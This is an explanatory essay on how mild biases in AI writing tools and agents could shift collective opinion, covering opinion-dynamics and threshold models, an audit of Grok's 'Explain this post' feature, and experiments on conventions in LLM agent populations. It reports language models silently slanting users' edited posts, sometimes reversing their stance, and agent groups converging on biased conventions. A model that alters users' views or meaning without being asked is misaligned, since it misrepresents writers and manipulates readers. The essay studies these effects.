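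Tsirtsis and colleagues built five classifiers for each topic to score texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier compares a text with the average favourable text and the average unfavourable text, and the results are combined into one score. The combined classifiers put about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. The researchers estimated the average bias for each model and topic, allowing for repeated edits of the same text and for differently worded requests.

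Google's gemma-3-12b-it showed a statistically significant bias on all six topics from Twitter. It made posts more favourable to feminism, legal abortion, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. Most of the other models had similar biases. When the instructions also told gemma-3-12b-it to support conservative views, the bias on abortion weakened and eventually reversed, which suggests that the scores measure a real effect.

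Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for this test. Models' stated opinions on a topic correlated at only 0.41 with the biases they added to other people's posts. On atheism, the models expressed a positive view but edited posts in the opposite direction.

Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edits that moved a text to the other side of the debate, because a writer would be unlikely to publish them. Such edits were common for some models. According to the classifiers, gemma-3-12b-it turned 61% of anti-feminist posts into pro-feminist ones, compared with 19% for gpt-5.6-luna. Another model rewrote a sarcastic post that called climate change a hoax as an appeal for climate action. Some of the flips may be errors by the classifiers, which were less accurate on feminism than on most topics. Including the flipped posts did not change the overall pattern of bias.

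### A model with AI between writers and readers

The model of Tsirtsis and colleagues builds on a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, and which researchers have since tested in experiments with people. Everyone starts with an innate opinion. At each step, they take a weighted average of that opinion and the opinions they perceive in the people who influence them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ(t)

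Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, xᵢ(0) is their innate opinion, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, between 0 and 1. Wᵢⱼ is the share of the social influence on person i that comes from person j. The new term, yⱼ(t), is the opinion that others perceive in person j after an AI system has edited or explained the post. The original rule uses person j's real opinion instead.

For the mathematical analysis, the AI system changes opinions in a linear way:

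y = mx + (1 − m)ν

The number ν is the opinion the system treats as neutral and leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that remains. If m is 0.9 and ν is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, a post at 40 becomes a post at 42. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare such a system to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes opinion.

The gain follows in a few steps. Let B be the one-off bias, the average amount by which the system changes people's innate opinions when it edits them once. Suppose everyone is equally stubborn and people who influence each other do so equally. If the average opinion has already shifted by s, readers perceive a shift of B + ms, which is the system's bias plus the part of the earlier shift that survives editing. They absorb only the share 1 − λ of it. The next shift is therefore:

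(1 − λ)B + m(1 − λ)s

The direct effect is (1 − λ)B and the gain is m(1 − λ). Dividing the direct effect by one minus the gain gives the final shift, which Tsirtsis and colleagues state as Proposition 3.3:

Final shift = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the factor is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so a two-point bias moves average opinion by 3.8 points. With λ = 0.1 and m = 0.95, it is 0.9/0.145, or about 6.2, and the same bias moves the average by 12.4 points. An average that began at 40 would then end above 52, past the midpoint. Each extra tenth of a point of bias adds the same amount to this shift, although commentators might well call crossing the midpoint a tipping point.

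| λ | m | Gain | Social multiplier | Final shift divided by one-off bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

The last column is lower than the multiplier because readers absorb only part of the bias. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the final shift is slightly smaller than the one-off bias even though the gain is 0.45.

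Whether the shift is exactly proportional depends on how the bias grows. If the system's neutral point moves twice as far from the population's average, the final shift doubles. But if the system pulls twice as hard towards the same neutral point, with m falling from 0.95 to 0.9 at λ = 0.1, the one-off bias doubles while the final shift becomes only about 1.5 times as large. The stronger edit preserves less of people's changed opinions as they circulate, which lowers the gain. The average can never move past the neutral point.

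These results depend mostly on λ, which Tsirtsis and colleagues varied rather than estimated from the users they simulated. The gains of 0.63 to 0.855 in the lower rows are higher than most of the peer-effect studies would support. With m = 0.9, a gain of 0.5 implies a λ of about 0.44 and a final shift of only 1.1 times the one-off bias. A gain of 0.2 implies a λ of 0.78 and a final shift of little more than a quarter of the bias. However, the model ignores the effect of a biased tool on the writer's own views, which was substantial in the autocomplete experiments.

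### Simulations and the Grok audit

Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped some of the simplifying assumptions and simulated the process on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter part had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. The researchers replaced the linear formula with curves fitted to edits made by gemma-3-12b-it, gave users varying stubbornness, and let only some of them use the tool.

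The main simulation was about abortion, and the average user began opposed. The larger the share of people using the tool, the more favourable the average opinion was after 100 steps. The figure of 8.9 times the one-off bias comes from runs in which 60% of users had the tool. The shift also depended on how stubborn people were and how many started on each side. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the tool favoured the minority.

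They also tested a version in which people became less stubborn as their contacts' opinions moved away from their own. In the simulations, this reduced the movement towards the tool's side rather than causing a runaway shift.

Tsirtsis and colleagues separately tested AI that affects readers instead of writers: X's "Explain this post" button, which asks the chatbot Grok for background on someone else's post. They recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's claims supported the post's stance about 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion rights. Most of this gap came from one guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". When the researchers removed it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

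The test used old posts on a single topic, but it shows that one sentence in a company's instructions can create a shared bias. If a company edited such a sentence, researchers could observe how collective opinion responds to a sudden change in the bias.

### Why the linear model cannot tip

The linear model can't tip because it has only one stable state. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove this by showing that each step shrinks differences. Suppose two copies of a population have the same innate opinions, network and AI tool, but an intense campaign has temporarily moved everyone in one copy up 10 points. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, each step multiplies the gap between the copies by 0.63, so it falls to 6.3 points, then to about 4, and is about 0.1 after ten steps. Both copies end in the same state, so the campaign has no lasting effect. Removing the tool undoes its effect for the same reason.

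This result requires everyone's gain, m(1 − λ), to be below 1. The model assumes that people are stubborn, always giving some weight to their innate opinions, and that m is below 1, so the tool brings opinions closer together. Either assumption alone would keep the gain below 1. The model also assumes that people respond linearly to the average opinion around them, so a contact's move from 50 to 51 counts as much as a move from 80 to 81. Models in which people act only once enough others have acted drop this assumption and can have several stable states.

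The assumption LLMs seem most likely to break is that edits are linear. A tool that makes posts more engaging may turn mild support into strong support and mild opposition into strong opposition. A Llama model's edit raised the score of one post on feminism from 70 to 97 out of 100. If a tool stretches differences around the middle of the scale by a factor of 1.6, and λ is 0.3, the gain there is 1.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.12. Because this is above 1, small differences would grow until people's innate opinions or the ends of the scale stopped them, and two stable states would become possible.

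Tsirtsis and colleagues used curved edits in their simulations, and the average opinion always settled, although some individuals' opinions kept changing. This does not show that the average has only one stable value. Each simulated population began at its innate opinions, so the simulations could have missed a second stable state. A direct test would start the same population from several levels of current opinion, keep its innate opinions fixed, and check whether every run ends at the same average.

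## Thresholds and how much people differ in them

Some decisions have no middle position. A worker joins a strike or stays at work, and a company lets an AI agent sign contracts or keeps a person in charge of them. In such cases, someone can ignore the first few people who act and then follow as soon as one more does, which the linear model leaves out.

### Granovetter's two crowds

The best-known model of such choices is in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His main example is a riot. The risk of arrest falls as more people join, so the decision to riot depends partly on how many others are already rioting. Instigators, who riot even when nobody else does, have a threshold of zero, and people who would never riot have a threshold of 100%.

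A person's threshold sums up everything that matters to them in one particular situation, so two people with the same threshold may have little else in common. Someone who joins in when their threshold is reached hasn't necessarily changed their mind. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it right to break the law or even much want to. They joined in because a boy who held back once others had started would lose status.

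Granovetter's example has 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 with someone with threshold 2. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

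Chance alone can produce such differences. Suppose a large city has the same even spread of thresholds, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So just over half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, while another crowd from the same city might riot on a large scale.

Cascades that depend on an unbroken chain are fragile. In some of Granovetter's simulations, people gave more weight to their friends' actions than to strangers'. For most of the friendship patterns he tried, usually only one person rioted, even in the first crowd. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes these groups less sensitive to tiny differences in thresholds, and therefore easier to predict.

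One missing person hardly matters in a population of millions, because many others have roughly the same threshold, but the overall shape of the distribution of thresholds still matters a great deal.

### The gain in a threshold model

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share x of the population is acting now, a share F(x) will act in the next round, and the process stops when x = F(x). To add an AI system's lean, let s be a shared nudge that affects everyone as much as seeing an extra share s of the population act. The population then settles where:

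x = F(x + s)

An assistant could supply such a nudge by describing a practice a little too favourably, which lowers everybody's threshold, or by overstating how common it is. Granovetter points out that his model still works if everyone misjudges participation by the same amount. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) gives a more general version of the model, with an incentive that acts on everyone equally. A nudge of 0.02 means two percentage points of other people's participation, not a two-point shift in opinion, and there is no standard way to convert one into the other.

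Suppose 40% of people are acting, and 0.8% of the population have thresholds between 40% and 41%. If another 1% of the population starts to act, 0.8% will follow. They will bring in roughly 0.64%, and so on. This is the series behind the social multiplier, with a gain of 0.8. In general, the gain is the density of thresholds at the current state, written f, which measures how tightly people's thresholds are packed around the present level of participation. A small nudge first recruits f × s of the population, and the social multiplier 1/(1 − f) then enlarges that:

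Change in x ≈ s × f/(1 − f)

Bouchaud reaches the same condition by tracing the effects of one person's switch. If each switch causes fewer than one further switch on average, every chain of switches eventually dies out. If each causes more than one, some chains spread through the whole population.

The gain in this model changes with participation. When 5% of people act, there may be few thresholds nearby and a gain close to zero, while the same population at 30% could have a gain above 1. Tipping needs thresholds bunched closely enough for their density to reach 1 at some level of participation, and something has to bring the population to that level.

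### How similar is similar enough

If thresholds follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), their density peaks at the mean, where it equals 0.399 divided by the standard deviation. The density therefore reaches 1 only if the standard deviation is about 0.40 or less. A constant in Bouchaud's review would put the limit at half this value, but his own condition for a jump gives 0.40.

A spread of 0.40 is fairly wide. If the mean threshold is 0.5, about two-thirds of people have thresholds between 10% and 90%, and roughly one in ten would act even if nobody else did. A population can therefore tip even when its members' thresholds differ a lot.

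The limit assumes that everyone reacts to the whole population, as people may do when they see opinion polls or download figures. If they watch only a few acquaintances, tipping can be harder. Bouchaud reports that, however strongly people imitate, jumps never happen when they stand in a line and watch the two people next to them, or when each has three contacts in a branching network. Jumps become possible with four contacts. Enough randomness in people's decisions also prevents jumps.

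The three populations in the table have the same mean threshold, 0.5, and differ only in how spread out their thresholds are. A population with a spread of 1.0 or 0.5 has one stable state, in which half its members act. A population with a spread of 0.25 has two, with about 3% and 97% acting. The table shows how many percentage points nudges of different sizes add to the share of people acting. It assumes that the behaviour is new, so the population with a spread of 0.25 starts in the lower state.

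| Shared nudge | Spread 1.0, from 50% | Spread 0.5, from 50% | Spread 0.25, from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.04 | 2.7 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.08 | 5.3 | 23.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.09 | 5.9 | 25.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.10 | 6.6 | 27.1 | 96.1 |

A nudge of 0.02 has the smallest effect on the population whose members are most alike. Most of them have thresholds near 50%, so when 3% of people are acting, hardly anyone is close to joining. The population with a spread of 0.5 and a gain of 0.8 moves much further because many of its members are close to changing their behaviour. When the spread is 1.0, about 31% of people would act whatever others did and another 31% would never act, so most people don't respond to each other.

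In the last column, participation jumps between nudges of 0.09 and 0.10 because the lower state disappears at about 0.091. Participation has reached 17% by then, and it climbs to 99%. If somebody removes the nudge afterwards, participation falls only to 97%. Returning to the lower state would take an equally strong push in the opposite direction. Similar thresholds thus reduce the effect of most small nudges but greatly increase the effect of a few.

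The outcome also depends on where a group starts. With a spread of 0.25 and no nudge, groups that start below 50% drift down to 3%, and groups that start above it rise to 97%. A nudge of 0.02 lowers that dividing line to about 45%, so a group that started at 47% would end up near the top instead of near the bottom. A mild bias could therefore decide the outcome for a group near the dividing line, though it would barely move a group that had already settled.

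The example also shows that the low gains estimated in peer-effect studies are weaker evidence against tipping than they look. A gain of 0.5 or less would imply a spread of at least 0.8, twice the limit for tipping, if the population were at the middle of its distribution. But the population with a spread of 0.25 can tip, and its gain is only about 0.27 while it rests in the lower state. That is less than the gain of 0.40 in the most varied population, which can never tip.

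### Why the nudge needed can be small

Populations of people with similar thresholds are not always hard to tip. The next table shows the smallest nudge that removes the lower state at each spread of thresholds, with the mean held at 0.5.

| Spread | Lower state with no nudge | Nudge that tips the population | Share acting just before the jump | Share acting after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18% | 0.016 | 30% | 86% |
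| 0.30 | 8% | 0.048 | 23% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 0.091 | 17% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 1% | 0.145 | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 0.10 | nearly 0% | 0.286 | 5% | nearly 100% |

A mild bias could tip the population in the first row, but would have almost no chance of tipping the one in the last. When people are nearly identical, they all wait for about the same number of others to act, so nobody starts. In a somewhat more varied population, some people will act early and others will follow, while enough thresholds are still close together for the cascade to keep growing. Populations just below the limit of 0.40 are therefore the most vulnerable to small shared biases, and above that limit the jump disappears.

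Granovetter found that greater variation in thresholds can trigger a cascade by itself. He modelled a crowd of 100 people with a mean threshold of 25 and gradually increased the spread. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the spread passed about 12.2. As the spread increased further, the number slowly declined towards 50. The average threshold had not changed, but the wider spread had produced enough people with very low thresholds to start the riot.

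A shared nudge can have the same effect. In Granovetter's example with a spread of 12, only about 4% of people riot, but a nudge of 0.4 percentage points would bring in practically everyone. With a spread of 10, it would take about 3.6 points. Granovetter remarks that nobody would identify a change as slight as the one in his example as the cause, because it would seem so insignificant compared with its effect. An investigator might overlook a half-point lean in an AI system for the same reason.

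*Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) shows that low thresholds alone aren't enough for a cascade. Thresholds must also be spread so that the cascade can pass through every intermediate stage. An AI system that made a few enthusiasts keener would do little if nobody else had a threshold low enough to follow them.

### Birth rates, mobile phones and applause

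Real thresholds are hard to observe before people act. Granovetter describes an early test in which David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than standard methods when those characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices.

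Quentin Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, looked for signs of imitation in the shape of social changes, which doesn't require anyone to measure individual thresholds. Suppose a behaviour spreads through several countries. Each country's rate of change rises to a peak and falls again, and the peak has a height h and a width w. If people decide independently and countries differ only in how varied their people are, a peak that is eight times narrower should be eight times as high. If people imitate each other almost strongly enough to cause a jump, the model gives:

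h ∝ w^(−2/3)

A peak that is eight times narrower should then be only four times as high. This prediction is appealing because it doesn't depend on the exact distribution of people's preferences.

Michard and Bouchaud tested it on birth rates in 12 European countries from 1950 to 2000, the number of mobile phones in five European countries from 1994 to 2003, and recordings of applause from audiences of about 1,000 people at concerts in one Paris studio.

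| Data | Predicted exponent with imitation | Exponent without imitation | Exponent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rates, 12 countries | 0.67 | 1 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones, 5 countries | 0.67 | 1 | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Applause, 17 recordings | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

Their paper's abstract swaps the first two results, but the analysis gives them as above. All three are close to the prediction and some way below 1.

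Birth rates and phone ownership still changed smoothly everywhere, which suggests that imitation sped up these changes but didn't cause tipping. Phone sales could not have jumped anyway, because companies can sell only so many phones at once. The applause comes closer to a test of tipping. Some applause faded over more than ten seconds, but some ended within about a second, the shortest time the recordings could show given the echo in the room. The model predicts such abrupt endings when people follow each other closely.

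Michard and Bouchaud admit that the data are noisy and that no single result is very impressive. They place more weight on the agreement between three such different cases. But the exponent falls below 1 whenever narrower peaks account for a smaller part of the total change, and a brief fashion on top of a slow trend might produce that pattern without much imitation.

A later experiment on applause casts doubt on the threshold explanation. Mann, Faria and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of audience applause*, filmed 107 students in six groups as each group listened to two talks. Of the rules they compared for when people start clapping, the one that fitted best was that each person's chance of starting rises in proportion to the share of the audience already clapping. A rule with something like a threshold fitted worse. Stopping followed a similar pattern, with a small extra effect from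 how long the person had been clapping.

Under this rule, one person clapping can still set off everybody else in a group, but there is no critical level below which nothing happens. The groups had only 13 to 20 members, so the experiment doesn't rule out thresholds in a concert hall. But its results mean that a sudden collective change is not enough evidence that people have thresholds. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, had already complained that researchers in this field produced many models and rarely checked them carefully against data.

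### When AI makes thresholds more alike

In the formula x = F(x + s), a shared bias s shifts everyone's threshold by the same amount, without changing how much the thresholds differ. Tipping is possible only if thresholds are already bunched together, or if AI systems also bunch them.

The clearest way for this to happen is for many copies of one model to act as agents, making decisions themselves instead of advising people. Copies with the same instructions might all switch at the same point, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the copies may have different information. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to translate this randomness into thresholds. In its setting, each agent decides whether to share a post, then decides again whenever another of its contacts has shared it.

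Suppose each agent has ten contacts and runs a copy of the same model, which never shares until three contacts have shared and then always does. Every copy has the same threshold. If the model instead has a 10% chance of sharing each time another contact shares, the copies behave as if they had widely different thresholds. A tenth share after the first contact does, another 9% after the second, and 35% still haven't shared after all ten have. So identical software doesn't guarantee identical thresholds, and they vary more when the model responds gradually to what others do than when it responds steeply.

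Agents with identical thresholds can tip a population even when they are a minority. In one hypothetical population, 90% are people, whose thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, and 10% are copies of one agent with a threshold of 0.4. The people could never tip by themselves. With no nudge, 33% of the population acts and the agents stay out. A shared nudge that lowers every threshold by 0.02 raises participation to about 38%, which looks like an ordinary social multiplier. At 0.022, the agents all switch, more people follow, and participation jumps to about 71%. If the nudge is then removed, participation falls only to 67%, because it is still above the agents' threshold.

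These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the agents' threshold being just above the current state. It also depends on people and agents responding to the same total, as they might in a market or on a platform that shows how many others have chosen an option. Agents from several companies would probably have different thresholds, which would break the jump into smaller steps.

The effect of one model advising many different people is less clear. Suppose each person's threshold becomes a weighted average of their own and one that the model's advice implies, with weight v on the model. If the model gives everyone the same advice, the spread is multiplied by 1 − v. A population with a spread of 0.5 would fall below the limit of 0.40 if v were above 0.2, while one with a spread of 1.0 would need a v above 0.6. We can't estimate realistic values of v from the biased autocomplete experiments,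 because they measured people's opinions and not how many others they would wait for.

Advice can also preserve or increase people's differences. An assistant that adapts to each user may give a cautious person reasons to be cautious and an adventurous one reasons to go ahead. People also use AI to different degrees, which limits the bunching but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Suppose the spread of thresholds in a population is 0.5, and only some people take the advice, giving it half the weight in their decisions. The spread among those people falls to 0.25. If the advice implies a threshold of 50%, the gain for the whole population reaches 1 once just over a quarter of people take it.

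## Payoffs from acting like others

A person's threshold describes when they will follow others, but not why. The reason matters because some collective shifts reverse once people learn more, while other shifts persist.

A coordination payoff is a benefit from matching others, whatever they choose. Drivers in Britain keep to the left because everyone else does, and they would want to keep to the right if everyone else did. Learning from others and imitation can also lead people to act alike, but without a coordination payoff. Someone choosing between two restaurants may learn from others by taking a crowd as a sign of good food, and someone at a concert may imitate their neighbours by clapping when they do.

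Better information affects these motives differently. A diner who learns that both kitchens are equally good can ignore the crowd, but a driver convinced that driving on the right is safer still has to keep left until the whole country changes over. A coordination payoff can therefore hold a population in a state that most of its members would like to leave, because nobody gains by switching alone.

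Many decisions mix the motives. A programmer who picks the most popular software library may take its popularity as evidence of quality. They also benefit from using a library their colleagues already know how to fix, and would do so even if they knew it was mediocre.

### A model of conformity

The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf put the desire to conform into a standard model of individual choice. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, assume that people want to behave like others but also have tastes of their own, which vary at random. In a simplified version, everyone chooses between options A and B, and m is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. It runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. Each person picks A with probability:

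½[1 + tanh(βm + h)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve. It is nearly equal to its input around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The number β measures how strongly the current majority pulls people towards it, and h is a lean that everyone shares. With h = 0.05, a person who ignored everyone else would choose A 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, which is a mild bias by most standards. The population settles where:

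m = tanh(βm + h)

For small values, this is roughly m = h/(1 − β), which is the social multiplier again with β as the gain. When β is 0.5, a lean of 0.05 produces an m of about 0.1. When β is 0.9, the formula gives 0.5, but the curve has begun to flatten and the true value is about 0.35. Doubling the lean to 0.1 raises m only to 0.50. A population just below the critical point therefore responds strongly to a small lean, but its response grows less than proportionally as the lean increases.

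Brock and Durlauf show that several equilibria exist once social interactions exceed a certain strength, which here is β = 1 when there is no lean. At β = 1.5, the even split is unstable, and the population ends up at m = 0.86 or m = −0.86, with 93% or 7% choosing A. A lean of 0.05 changes these values of m to 0.88 and −0.83. The table shows the share of people choosing A. The populations in the last two rows had already settled on B before the lean appeared.

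| β | No lean | h = 0.05 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 1.1, settled on B | 25% | 82% | 85% |
| 1.5, settled on B | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The population with β = 1.1 jumps when the lean reaches about 0.02, which would make a lone person choose A only 51% of the time. With β = 1.5, it jumps at about 0.21. The threshold model shows the same pattern, since a high β has the same effect as closely bunched thresholds, and populations just past the critical point are again the easiest to tip.

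The equation is the same whatever people's reasons for following the majority, so researchers who measure β from behaviour alone can't tell whether people are coordinating, imitating or learning. A population that only imitates can also have two stable states.

### Language models that follow the majority

LLMs fit this curve well. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) simulated groups of agents that all ran the same model. At each step, one agent saw every other agent's opinion and stated which one it wanted to support. The opinions were meaningless letters and the agents earned nothing by agreeing, so any pull towards the majority was imitation.

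In groups of 50, all ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the tanh curve closely. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. Full agreement also becomes harder in larger groups because a few agents keep straying from the majority by chance. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that full agreement requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. From these two trends, they estimate a critical group size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000.

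A later paper, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), suggests that the limit comes from difficulty reading long lists rather than reluctance to conform. Itkin gave six models the same prompt. All of them recognised a strong majority, such as 75 to 25, in lists of any length, but some had trouble seeing a narrow majority in a long list. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals for each side, its majority force stopped falling as the group grew. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, counted perfectly without the totals and showed no limit.

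Itkin puts the limit for GPT-4o at about 900 agents, far above the original study's 80. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Itkin's limit is the size at which β falls to 1, while De Marzo and colleagues use the size at which β falls to the higher value needed for full agreement. Itkin doesn't claim to match their figures, and the test of the totals used only two models. But if the explanation is right, a website that displays vote counts or download figures would let even weaker models follow a majority at any scale.

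De Marzo and colleagues deliberately removed the lean h. Most models slightly preferred one letter, so the researchers kept swapping the labels at random to cancel the preference. When they labelled the opinions "yes" and "no" instead, the models preferred "yes" too strongly for swapping to cancel it. The experiments therefore measure how strongly agents follow each other, but not what happens when they also share a bias.

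### Rewarding agents for agreement

A group based mainly at City St George's, University of London, has studied both together in a series of word games. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used the naming game, which had already been tested with human players. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents pick a name from the same list without seeing each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. This is a pure coordination payoff, because no name is worth more than another.

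Flint Ashery and colleagues ran populations of 24 agents on four models, with ten letters to choose from. Each agent's prompt contained the results of its last five interactions. No agent was told that it belonged to a population or that it should seek general agreement, yet every population settled on a single letter. For three of the four models, this took at most 15 rounds of 24 interactions each.

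Some letters won far more often than others, though we would expect each to win equally often. The researchers traced this in a version with only the letters Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time because of how the model reacted to its own history. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, returned to M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing such a model one answer at a time would not reveal this bias.

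Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with 11 pairs of words prone to social bias, such as "husband" and "wife". They recorded the probability that each of four models would choose either word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then simulated populations from these records. Running 1,000 games for each pair and varying the number of agents therefore took little compute.

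Interaction sometimes created a preference that single agents lacked, sometimes amplified one they had, and sometimes reversed it. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his". A forecast based only on the preferences of individual agents could therefore get even the direction of the collective effect wrong.

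The outcome also depended on population size. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations of them settled on "African" in 63% of games at the smallest of four sizes, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Chance decides the outcome only in small groups.

In the conformity model with β = 1.5 and a lean of 0.05 towards A, a population ends up mostly choosing A if more than 45% choose it at the start, and mostly choosing B if fewer do. If everyone's first choice is a fair coin toss, the share choosing A starts above 45% about 73% of the time in a group of 24, 86% in a group of 100 and 99.9% in a group of 1,000. This calculation ignores chance events after the first choice, but it shows how a lean too weak to dislodge an established convention can almost guarantee which convention a large new population adopts.

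The same averaging lets a shared bias survive in any large population, but with coordination payoffs the surviving bias determines which of two very different states the population ends up in.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

To test what could dislodge an established convention, researchers usually add committed agents, which use a rival name in every interaction whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of such agents that overturns the convention. According to Flint Ashery and colleagues, it is 10% to 40% of a population in theoretical models and was 25% in a laboratory experiment with people. Observational estimates range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in company leadership.

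Results for LLMs also vary widely. In the experiments of Flint Ashery and colleagues, a single committed agent among 48 (2%) was enough to replace the established name in one Llama 3 population, while a Llama 2 population required a 67% majority. The critical mass depended on the model and on which name was established, since names that usually won from a fresh start were also harder to replace. One Llama 3.1 population abandoned its weaker name without any committed agents.

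*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass for many pairs of words and estimated it for very large populations. In a population of agents running a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, a committed group of 3% could shift the convention from one emotion word to another. Shifting it back took more than 63%. Another pair of words was more balanced, at 21% in one direction and 29% in the other.

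AI agents have no general critical mass. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), which covers a broader set of models, reports that two models tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more. Two others never gave up their convention at any share tested, and two never formed one. The human figure of 25% would have been too high for some models and too low for others.

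Committed agents are a poor stand-in for a mild bias, though, because they push as hard as possible and are few in number, while a mild bias pushes weakly on everyone. The conformity model allows a rough comparison. If a share c of the population always chooses A and the rest have no lean, the population settles where:

m = c + (1 − c) tanh(βm)

The table shows how large a committed share, or how strong a shared lean, it takes to tip a population that has settled on B. The highest β in the table is the value De Marzo and colleagues used to match GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour.

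| β | Committed share needed | Shared lean h needed | How often a lone person with that lean picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.4% | 0.02 | 51% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 0.21 | 60% |
| 3.75 | 28% | 1.93 | 98% |

A mild bias could overturn the convention only in the first row. In the last row, a critical mass of 28% is enough, but an assistant that influenced everyone would have to be almost completely one-sided to have the same effect. The critical-mass results are therefore good evidence that populations of agents can tip, but much weaker evidence that mild biases would tip them.

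A slight preference can act like a committed minority if an agent turns it into a fixed habit. Temperature is the setting that controls the randomness in an LLM's word choices. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so a model that prefers A by 51% to 49% picks A every time. A coding assistant with a slight preference for one library might likewise start every new project with it, without checking what other teams use. Those projects would then behave like a committed minority. An assistant that checks first would probably follow the existing convention instead.

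### Why word games say little about people

Some critics think models converge in the naming game because they learned from their training data that players of such games converge, in which case the result isn't a discovery. The naming-game researchers answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they wanted to see how LLM populations behave in a well-established setting, and that agreement between two agents doesn't guarantee agreement across a population. For forecasting, where the agents learned to converge matters much less than whether they would also converge in situations that look nothing like a published experiment.

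The design of the London group's naming-game experiments has other limits. Every population ran a single model, whereas real agents will come from several companies, and the "her" and "his" result suggests that a mixture of models could behave differently from any of those models alone. Partners met at random and anonymously. Both names were always worth the same number of points, so no agent had to give up something it valued. A person deciding whether to abandon a religious custom or a professional standard has far more at stake than 100 points, and remembers more than five interactions.

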